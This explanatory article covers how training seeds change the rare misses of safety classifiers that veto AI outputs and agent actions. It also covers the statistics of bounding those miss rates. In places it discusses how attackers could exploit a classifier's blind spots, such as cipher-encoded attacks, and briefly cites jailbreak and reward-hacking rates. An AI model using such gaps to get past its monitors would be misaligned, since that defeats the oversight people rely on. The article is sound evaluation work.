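# Seed sensitivity of rare catastrophic errors in learned safety classifiers

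## What is a veto model, and what does a training seed change?

A safety classifier is a trained model that labels another system's input, output or proposed action as dangerous or acceptable. If a "dangerous" label stops the output or action, the classifier is a veto model. Developers place veto models in front of chatbots and AI agents, which run commands, send messages and change files on a user's behalf. A veto model's value depends mostly on the few dangerous cases it lets through. Those cases can change when a developer retrains the same model and changes only the training seed, a random number. This dependence on the seed is called seed sensitivity. It matters most where errors are rare and a single one does severe harm, because even a large test then yields only a handful of errors.

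A veto works as a gate that an action must pass before it runs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for an agent, in which a second model predicts the consequences of each action the agent proposes. If the action is blocked, the agent proposes a revision, and the gate checks it as a new case. The paper compares this with an advisory arrangement, which has no veto because the agent may read the warning and act anyway. The classifier in Claude Code, a coding agent, is a deployed example of a veto. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it reviews the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

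A dangerous case is one that the veto model should block. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous case that the model lets through, and a catastrophic miss is one whose harm is severe. A false block, or false positive, is an acceptable case that the model blocks. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the model misses, and it is meaningful only for a stated distribution of cases. Anthropic warns, for example, that a miss rate measured on synthetic attacks is not the rate on real traffic.

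Most veto models produce a score and block when it is above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer acceptable cases but lets more dangerous ones through, sometimes many more. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, to write out some reasoning and then label text as safe or unsafe. At the default threshold of 0.5, it missed 23.1% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones, on average over nine test sets. When the threshold was high enough to hold false flags to 1%, it missed 86.2% of unsafe texts. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-block rate at the same threshold.

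The base rate is the share of dangerous cases among everything that reaches the veto model. It sets how many misses to expect in use:

expected misses = number of cases × base rate × miss rate

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions contain about 100 dangerous ones, and a miss rate of 0.12% lets through 0.12 of them on average, or one in roughly eight million actions. The base rate also settles what a block means. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor AI agents, gives the formula for precision, the share of blocks that hit a truly dangerous case:

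precision = (base rate × share of dangerous cases caught) ÷ (base rate × share of dangerous cases caught + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate)

Suppose a model catches 99.4% of dangerous cases and falsely blocks 1% of acceptable ones. At a base rate of 2%, about two in three of its blocks are correct. At a base rate of one in 10,000, only one in a hundred is correct, even though the model and its miss rate are unchanged.

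### Why accuracy and F1 hide a handful of misses

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. When dangerous cases are rare, it depends almost entirely on the verdicts for acceptable cases. Zhao and colleagues saw this in recorded agent sessions, where models were fairly accurate but missed a substantial share of the risky actions.

Many evaluations prefer the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, recall being the share of dangerous cases caught (one minus the miss rate). In counts:

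F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false blocks + misses)

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, defines both error rates and recommends F1 as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments. That recommendation may be fair for ordinary moderation, but F1 fails for rare severe errors, as a hypothetical test set of 2,000 dangerous and 98,000 acceptable cases shows.

| Invented model | Misses | False blocks | Accuracy | F1 |
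|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 980 | 99.020% | 0.8032 |
| Y | 12 | 960 | 99.028% | 0.8036 |

Accuracy and F1 both rank Y above X. Y saves 20 acceptable cases from being blocked but lets 12 dangerous ones through, and accuracy weights those errors equally. F1 gives a miss more weight, but in this test set only about one and a half times as much as a false block. That is far too little if one of the twelve misses wipes a production database.

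F1 also depends on the share of acceptable cases in the test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes this weakness in work on language models that grade other models. If the test set had 2,000 acceptable cases instead of 98,000 and Y's false-block rate stayed the same, Y's F1 would rise from 0.80 to 0.99, even though it would still make all twelve misses.

The inversion also occurs in real models. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict generally raised accuracy. But when false flags were limited to 1%, their trained safety classifier missed 86.2% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 60.0% without it. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, so wrong verdicts had scores as extreme as right ones and no threshold could separate them.

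### What the training seed fixes

Training a neural network involves many random choices. A computer makes them using a random number generator, and one starting number, the seed, determines the generator's entire sequence. The rest of the training procedure, including the data, the network's design, the learning rate and the number of steps, is the recipe. One execution of a recipe is a run, and the trained model it produces is a checkpoint.

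Developers often build a safety classifier by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning still involves random choices. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated two of them for BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. One seed set the starting weights of the new output layer, which held 0.0006% of the parameters, and another set the order of the training examples. The two seeds contributed about equally to the variation in the results.

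Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, add three sources of variation: random alterations of the training examples, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and low-level graphics-card routines whose results vary slightly between executions. No seed controls those routines, so two runs with the same seed may still differ unless the developer forces the routines into a repeatable mode, which reduced speed by about 15% in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

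Even a tiny difference can make two training runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with the same random choices, but in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest step the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41.27% of test images correctly and the other 30.85%. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, with accuracies of 90.12% and 90.0%.

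Each training step computes a correction from the current weights, so a small difference in the weights changes the next correction, which changes the weights further, and so on for thousands of steps. Training lowers both runs' error on the training data, but it does nothing to bring their weights closer together, and a deep network has a great many settings of its weights that fit the data about equally well. A linear model doesn't have this range of equally good settings, and when Summers and Dinneen made the same one-bit change in one, its weights stayed close to those of the original run throughout training.

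In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy, and then trained both on identical data in identical order. Changing a single weight very early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Along the straight line between their final sets of weights, the error rose and then fell. Two networks can also look different only because the same neurons are in a different order, but reordering the neurons did not remove this rise in error. They take this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions, though they concede that a better reordering method might reduce the rise.

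Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity to a single disturbance fell quickly, within the first 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen still found nearly full variation when runs began to differ only after 50 of 500 passes through the training data. The most likely reason for the difference is that their runs kept receiving different random choices until training ended, as ordinary runs do, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed training only once. Pretrained models were far more stable than networks trained from scratch, but fine-tuned language models still diverged, and longer pretraining made them less stable in some tasks.

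Runs with equal accuracy can still make different errors. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned one language model with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed close to 85%, but an average pair of runs disagreed on about 5% of the answers. In a veto model, a miss is a dangerous case whose score falls below the threshold. Most dangerous cases may score far above it in every run. For the few that are near the threshold, or of a kind that the training data barely covers, the score can depend on the run's final weights, and a shift too small to show up in accuracy can move several of them across the threshold.

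### The sampling seed is something else

A language model writes by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. The sampling seed, which is easy to confuse with the training seed, fixes those draws and doesn't change the model's weights. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four language models on 876 harmful prompts, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the draws are). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the outcome changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Larsen didn't retrain the models, so the result is relevant to how often to repeat a prompt but doesn't show what a second training run would have produced.

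At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so the sampling seed has no effect, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) notes. The same model can still give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 answers to a single prompt at temperature 0, of which 80 were distinct. The answers varied with the server's load, because the number of requests processed together changes the order of additions inside the model, and therefore the rounding. After the engineers made the arithmetic independent of that number, all 1,000 answers were identical.

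A veto model that writes out reasoning before its verdict is affected by both the training seed and the sampling seed. One that reads its score directly from the probability of the word "unsafe" has no sampling step, so only the training seed matters. Sampling noise varies from call to call, so a developer can reduce it by running the model several times and combining the verdicts. This doesn't remove the effect of the training seed, which is fixed in the weights. A checkpoint that misses some kind of attack because of its training seed will miss it on every call until someone replaces the checkpoint, and an attacker who finds the gap can use it repeatedly.

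### One checkpoint, or all the runs of a recipe?

"The miss rate" can describe either a single trained model or the procedure that produced it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), who trained BERT 25 times with different seeds for *The MultiBERTs*, call the trained model an artifact to distinguish it from the procedure. Their notation adapts easily to veto models.

Let m(s) be the true miss rate of the checkpoint trained with seed s, over the whole distribution of dangerous cases. Nobody observes m(s), but a test on n dangerous cases with k(s) misses gives the estimate k(s)/n, which would vary somewhat with the choice of test cases. The recipe has a distribution of miss rates, which consists of the values of m(s) across all the seeds a developer might use.

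Someone about to deploy one frozen checkpoint needs m(s) for that checkpoint, but someone choosing between recipes, or retraining every month as new attacks appear, needs the distribution of m(s), since the next run will be a new draw from it. Sellam and colleagues summarise the distribution by its mean, which suits research on average performance. The developer of a veto model would also want to know the probability that the next run's true rate will exceed the tolerable limit, and this can differ widely between two recipes with the same mean.

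### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer trains two recipes, A and B, with ten seeds each and tests all twenty checkpoints on the same 2,000 dangerous cases. Missing any of these cases would be catastrophic. The table gives the misses for each run. The runs are numbered arbitrarily, so run 4 of A does not correspond to run 4 of B.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
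|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Recipe B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Each recipe has 24 misses in 20,000 tests, a pooled rate of 0.12%. Four of recipe A's runs had no misses, while every run of recipe B had at least one. But two of A's runs account for 19 of its 24 misses. The worse of the two had twelve misses, a rate of 0.6%, which is three times the rate of B's worst runs. A developer who trained recipe A only once might have gotten that run or one with no misses.

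A's counts look overdispersed, meaning they vary more than independent errors at one common rate would, but ten small counts may be too few to tell. The 2,000 cases are also only a sample of the dangers a deployed model would encounter. Are the two recipes equally safe?

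## What can a test of one trained model show about rare errors?

In the invented example, the checkpoint from run 1 of recipe A blocked all 2,000 dangerous cases in the test set. Its observed miss rate was zero, but it may still miss dangerous cases that were not in the test set.

If a checkpoint's true miss rate is m, it blocks a randomly drawn dangerous case with probability 1 − m, and it blocks n independent cases with probability (1 − m)^n. A checkpoint with a true rate of 0.1% would therefore produce a clean result on 2,000 cases 13.5% of the time. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

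(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 2,000 cases the bound is 0.15%. When m is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − m is close to −m, so n × m is close to −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and the bound is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical journal article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. No series had reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

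The 95% confidence level means that if testers used this method on many checkpoints, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that run 1 has a 95% chance of a true rate below 0.15%, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which an older X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one, only because so few patients have received it. Using the bound can even make a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive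 for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and at 5.3% with the paper's best estimate of that rate.

### When there are a few misses

The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, has zero width when there are no misses. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximate methods cannot be applied in that case. The Clopper–Pearson interval works for any count because it uses the binomial distribution directly. For k misses in n cases, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability:

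sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(n − i) = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. A developer who wants only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, and for k = 0 this gives the formula for a clean result. For the invented recipe A:

| Misses in 2,000 | Runs | Observed rate | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
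| 0 | 1, 3, 6, 9 | 0% | 0–0.18% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 2, 7, 10 | 0.05% | 0.001–0.28% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.01–0.36% | 0.31% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.35% | 0.14–0.72% | 0.66% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.60% | 0.31–1.05% | 0.97% |

The runs with no misses and the run with two could easily have the same true miss rate. Run 8 is harder to reconcile with a rate as low as 0.15%. Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be somewhat wider than necessary, because counts are whole numbers and the method guarantees at least 95% coverage.

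Turned around, the same formulas give the number of test cases needed to bound a rate:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 474,385 |

Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. A good checkpoint can also easily fail a test that allows no misses. With 2,995 cases, a checkpoint whose true rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would have at least one miss 78% of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses gives such a checkpoint a better chance of passing without relaxing the limit.

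### How far should a clean result shift belief?

A bound doesn't say how strongly a result favours one possible rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. The paper is about harmful answers to test prompts, but the argument carries over if a miss takes the place of a harmful answer. Kaur compares an elevated rate, p_u, with an acceptable one, p_s, and divides the probability of a clean result under the first by its probability under the second:

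likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of making no errors on them, and one with a rate of 0.05% has a 77.1% chance. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of 0.77. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. After a test with no errors, someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

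A clean result on the 2,000 cases of the invented example gives a ratio of 0.37 for the same two rates, which would take even odds down to about 27%. To reach a chosen ratio τ, a test needs about

n = −ln τ ÷ [p_u × (1 − r)], where r = p_s ÷ p_u

clean cases. With p_u at 0.1% and r at one half, halving the odds takes 1,386 cases and reducing them a hundredfold takes 9,204. Kaur sets τ by the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, τ should be 0.01.

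For a fixed number of trials, there is a largest factor by which one result can shift the odds, which Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. Solving the formula for p_u instead of n gives the lowest rate at which a clean result reaches the chosen ratio. With 100,000 trials, r at one half and τ at one half, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, even a test with no errors in 100,000 trials doesn't halve the odds of the elevated rate. Kaur concludes that for rates this low, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

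The algebra is sound, but the location of the boundary depends on the budget and on τ. If the odds must fall tenfold, the boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000. With ten million trials, the boundary for halving the odds falls to about 1.4 in ten million. Many veto models need little enough compute to run that often. A shortage of distinct dangerous cases with reliable labels is more likely to limit testing.

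### One miss against a clean result

For a result with exactly one miss, the likelihood ratio is

(1 ÷ r) × [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

With 520 prompts and the same two rates this is 1.54. On a logarithmic scale, a single failure shifts the odds towards the elevated rate 1.7 times as far as a clean result shifts them away from it. The imbalance grows as the rates fall, and at 0.01% against 0.005% the factor is about 26. At higher rates the order reverses, and at 1% against 0.5% the clean result is the stronger evidence by a factor of 1.4. The two are equal when p_u is about

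ln(1 ÷ r) ÷ [2n × (1 − r)]

which is 0.133% for 520 trials and 0.0007% for 100,000.

Whether one miss counts against the checkpoint depends on which rates are being compared. In the invented example, a single miss in 2,000 cases has a ratio of 0.74 for 0.1% against 0.05%, so it slightly favours the lower rate, because a rate of 0.1% would produce two misses on average. If the developer needs to rule out 0.01% in favour of 0.005%, the same miss has a ratio of 1.81 and counts against the checkpoint. A miss that recurs whenever someone repeats the case proves that the checkpoint has a gap, whatever it implies about the rate.

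Kaur extends the formula to attackers who adapt their attempts as they go. In this version, p_u and p_s are the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and a safe one, respectively. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test to distinguish a 0.1% error rate from a 0.05% rate. If they are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did in the first case. To be informative, an attack therefore has to fail against safe models as well as succeed against unsafe ones. Measuring the 90% requires a model known to be unsafe, such as a checkpoint with a known gap. The campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the attacker sends, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

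### Tests for absence, and when to stop

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test against a stated limit. The tester assumes that the true failure rate is at or above the limit, and rejects this only if a rate equal to the limit would give at most a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as the test found, or fewer. When the test finds no failures, this is the same as the rule of three. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found several that had reported a dangerous capability as absent after too few trials to support the limits implied by the evaluations' policy claims.

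They also correct for testing several capabilities at once, since each test is another chance to pass something unsafe. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of tests. For a veto model with 20 kinds of dangerous case, each kind would get 0.25%, and bounding its miss rate at 0.1% would take about 6,000 cases without a miss instead of 3,000.

An ordinary test also requires the tester to fix the number of cases in advance. Suppose a tester plans a test of 2,995 cases with no misses allowed, extends it to 4,742 cases with one miss allowed after the first miss, and extends it again to 6,294 with two allowed after the second. Each test alone would pass a checkpoint with a true miss rate of 0.1% about 5% of the time. Done in sequence, the tests give that checkpoint a 7.6% chance of passing within two attempts and 9.4% within three. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026)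 note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation, without limit, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

A sequential probability ratio test avoids this by keeping a running likelihood ratio. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the developer hopes for a rate of 0.01%. The ratio starts at 1, each blocked case multiplies it by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009, and each miss divides it by ten. The tester stops and accepts the checkpoint when the ratio reaches 20, which takes about 3,330 cases if there are no misses. Each miss adds about 2,560 cases. For a checkpoint at or above the limit, the ratio cannot grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than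 a fixed-size test when the capability is absent.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for audits in which the auditor chooses each new group of cases based on earlier results. Passing such an audit clears the model only against that auditor's strategy. The result would apply to the model as a whole only if the auditor could be relied on to find any weak spot that existed.

A model may also fail in a way that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid if testers check it after every case and stop when it is low enough. In simulations that drew on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, the true probability fell slowly, from around 15% to below 10% over 3,000 sessions,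 because rare kinds of failure kept turning up. The method does not account for how much harm a failure would do. Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too unlikely to appear in any sample could do unlimited damage.

### Near-duplicate cases

All these calculations assume independent cases, but developers often write test cases from templates or paraphrase existing ones, and a checkpoint that blocks one version will usually block the others. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

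design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ

Here c is the number of cases in each group of near-duplicates, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. If the invented test set consisted of 80 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the 2,000 cases would be equivalent to about 590 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate after a test with no errors would rise from 0.15% to about 0.5%. If ρ were 1, the 2,000 cases would be equivalent to 80 independent ones, and the bound would be 3.7%.

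Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the miss rate varies from group to group. For the same 80 templates and a ρ of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.3%. The heuristic overstates how much grouping raises the bound here, but the model's bound is still twice what the developer would have reported by treating the 2,000 cases as independent.

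Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, but the card reported only the number of prompts. Kaur computes an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt and points out that the rate per response, which matters more to users, cannot be calculated from the published figures. A veto model whose score involves no sampling gives the same verdict every time it runs on a case, so repeat runs do not increase n.

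### Cases unlike those in deployment

A bound on the miss rate applies only to the distribution that supplied the test cases. Suppose the hypothetical checkpoint misses every attack written in a particular cipher, and these attacks make up 0.1% of the distribution from which the developer draws the test. There is a 13.5% chance that none of the 2,000 test cases uses the cipher, in which case the developer could not detect the gap from the test results. If attackers then discover the gap and use the cipher in a fifth of their attempts, the miss rate in deployment will be at least 20%, even though the reported bound was 0.15%.

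Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weak evidence about veto models because the queries came from ordinary use, and a good test of attacks should look different from ordinary use. Comparing the test prompts with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

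In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the test resemble deployment. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in real use, this method had predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for one form of reward hacking, in which a model games its training objective, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. A binomial interval does not account for this kind of error, which here was a factor of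 21.

If testers know exactly how the test distribution differs from the deployment distribution, they can correct for the difference by weighting each case by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. Li and colleagues use this weighting, which is also the basis of importance sampling, to extend their bound. It can't correct for an attack that nobody thought to include, because the test contains no cases of that attack to weight.

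### Wrong labels

Suppose that 0.5% of the 2,000 cases labelled dangerous are in fact acceptable. A checkpoint that correctly lets those ten through will appear to have missed them, and a true miss rate of 0.1% adds about two more. That makes about twelve apparent misses, as many as run 8 had, but ten of them are labelling errors. Labelling errors can't fully explain run 8 in the invented example, because runs 1, 3, 6 and 9 blocked all 2,000 cases, including any that were mislabelled. A developer should still have people reread run 8's twelve cases, which takes very little time.

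Labelling errors distort the measured miss rate far more when the cases come from real traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, and an automated judge labels all 100 correctly but also labels 0.1% of the acceptable actions as dangerous. The "dangerous" set then holds about 200 actions, half of them acceptable. A veto model with a true miss rate of 0.1% and a false-block rate of 1% would correctly let through nearly all of the acceptable half, so its measured miss rate would be about 50%.

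The low base rate causes this, and it also lowers the precision of a veto model's blocks. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) found the same effect in screening newborns for a disorder that affects one in 250,000. The share of positive results that were correct depended heavily on the false-positive rate and much less on how many of the sick babies the test caught.

The opposite error, in which the judge labels a dangerous action as acceptable, is harder to notice because the action never enters the set of dangerous cases. If the veto model also allows the action, the test counts that as a correct verdict. A judge built from a similar language model may overlook the same attacks as the veto model, and the measured miss rate will then be too low for those attacks.

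Li and colleagues partly address this problem by checking a random sample of the judge's labels against the truth and using the errors they find to correct the bound. Bringing the probability of an unseen kind of failure below 10% took an average of 896 true labels and 8,943 sessions with this method, compared with 3,045 sessions when every session had a true label. The correction works only if every real failure has some chance of being checked, including those the judge labelled as acceptable. Checking only the cases the judge flags would remove false alarms but would not find the failures it missed.

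## How much do the error counts move between seeds and after small changes?

Retraining a language model with a new seed usually leaves its average score almost unchanged but can greatly change how it handles rare kinds of cases. Most of the evidence comes from general text classifiers and from chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, not from veto models. Published results for two recent safety classifiers include how much F1 varied between seeds, but not how much the number of misses varied. Estimates of how much the number of catastrophic misses varies are therefore largely inferred from related models.

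### Agreement on the standard test, disagreement on a rare construction

In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, a task unrelated to safety. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, whose sentences resemble the training data.

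The same runs were then tested on sentence pairs designed to produce errors in models that use a shortcut, predicting that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on the shortcut will predict that it does. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs.

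The runs were reasonably consistent on five of this test set's six categories. Nearly all the variation came from the sixth, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first and doesn't follow from it. McCoy and colleagues think this happens because training can reach many equally good solutions. Similarly, one run of a veto model might block nearly all attacks of a rare kind and another might miss most of them. If a standard test included only a few such attacks, the difference would hardly affect the score.

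Some errors occur with every seed. Of the 9,815 examples in the standard test, all 100 runs got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Those 526 make up about a third of an average run's errors, though some are probably mislabeled. Comparing seeds won't reveal a veto model's gaps if every run shares them.

Sellam and colleagues also varied pretraining, the initial training on general text before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of their 25 pretrained copies of BERT five times. On the standard test for the same task, two runs from the same pretrained copy agreed on 93.6% of examples, and two from different copies agreed on 90.1%. On the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, agreement fell to 88.3% and 81.9%, so the runs disagreed nearly twice as often as on the standard test. Accuracy on these harder pairs varied by almost 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

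### Chatbots fine-tuned with several seeds

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests is closer to a veto model, since it also has to tell dangerous requests from acceptable ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on two sets of ordinary instructions with all safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and instruction set with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every checkpoint 440 harmful requests, and an automated judge counted how many it fulfilled.

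Among the 20 combinations of model, data and training length, the widest gap between seeds was for a Llama model with one billion parameters after four passes. Depending on the seed, it fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Sampling noise seems to have widened the gap. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. These failure rates are hundreds of times higher than would be acceptable in a veto model, and a nine-point spread at 80% is a poor guide to the spread at 0.1%.

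*ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) gives raw failure counts for a Turkish chatbot with 151 million parameters. One check tested whether the chatbot could still give the user's name after a long story. Three runs of the same recipe failed it 46, 30 and 59 times in 200 trials. With an earlier recipe and only 50 trials, three seeds produced 3, 9 and 18 failures. The runs' helpfulness scores were 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2, while the last fourteen checkpoints, from all the recipes Teke tried, ranged from 75 to 82. Teke concluded that two seeds aren't enough to tell a better recipe from a lucky one at this scale.

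Unlike the name check, which measures memory, the chatbot's main safety check tested whether it refused requests about chemical, biological and incendiary agents. It refused all 64, and Teke reports that this result held across seeds. But 64 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.6%, so two runs with failure rates of 4% and 0.04% could both pass. An earlier model's perfect score on the same check was misleading because the training data contained the check's request templates. When Teke reworded the requests, that model refused only 34 of 64.

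### The same data and safety training, but different failures

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 75 pretrained models with one billion parameters each, using three pretraining seeds for each of 25 collections of training text. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Every model responded to each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times, and an automated judge recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

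They then correlated these per-prompt failure rates between every pair of models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, they corrected the correlations for sampling noise, so that two identical models would have a correlation of 1. For the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, the last column of the table gives the share on which the other model did the same.

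| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Reliable failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The pretraining text, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Pretraining again on the same text changed which prompts broke a model almost as much as pretraining on different text. Different text had the larger effect for all 25 collections of text. Models from the same pretraining run failed on more similar sets of prompts than models that shared only the text, and for one collection this difference also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters. Using only its failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts, a model could be matched to its pretraining run, out of 75 candidates, 98% of the time.

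The judge put the average failure rate at 53%, but correcting for its errors using human labels lowered the estimate to 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, and they also found that models sharing a pretraining run failed on more similar sets of prompts than models that didn't.

A quarter of one model's reliable failures were not reliable failures in the most closely related model, so the order of the safety training matters more than the correlation of 0.984 may suggest. Some of that difference is sampling noise, because a prompt with a true failure rate near 90% can land on either side of the threshold. The rest is movement across the threshold, which changes a veto model's misses but can have little effect on a correlation over thousands of prompts.

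The text had more influence on how often a model failed than on where it failed. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in average failure rates to the choice of text, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety training. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the text's share runs from 12% to 70%. In the judge's raw figures, a single model's failure rate was typically 3.4 percentage points from the average for its text, about as much as the averages varied between texts. When Chang and colleagues compared two texts using one model from each, they ranked the texts in the wrong order 23% of the time.

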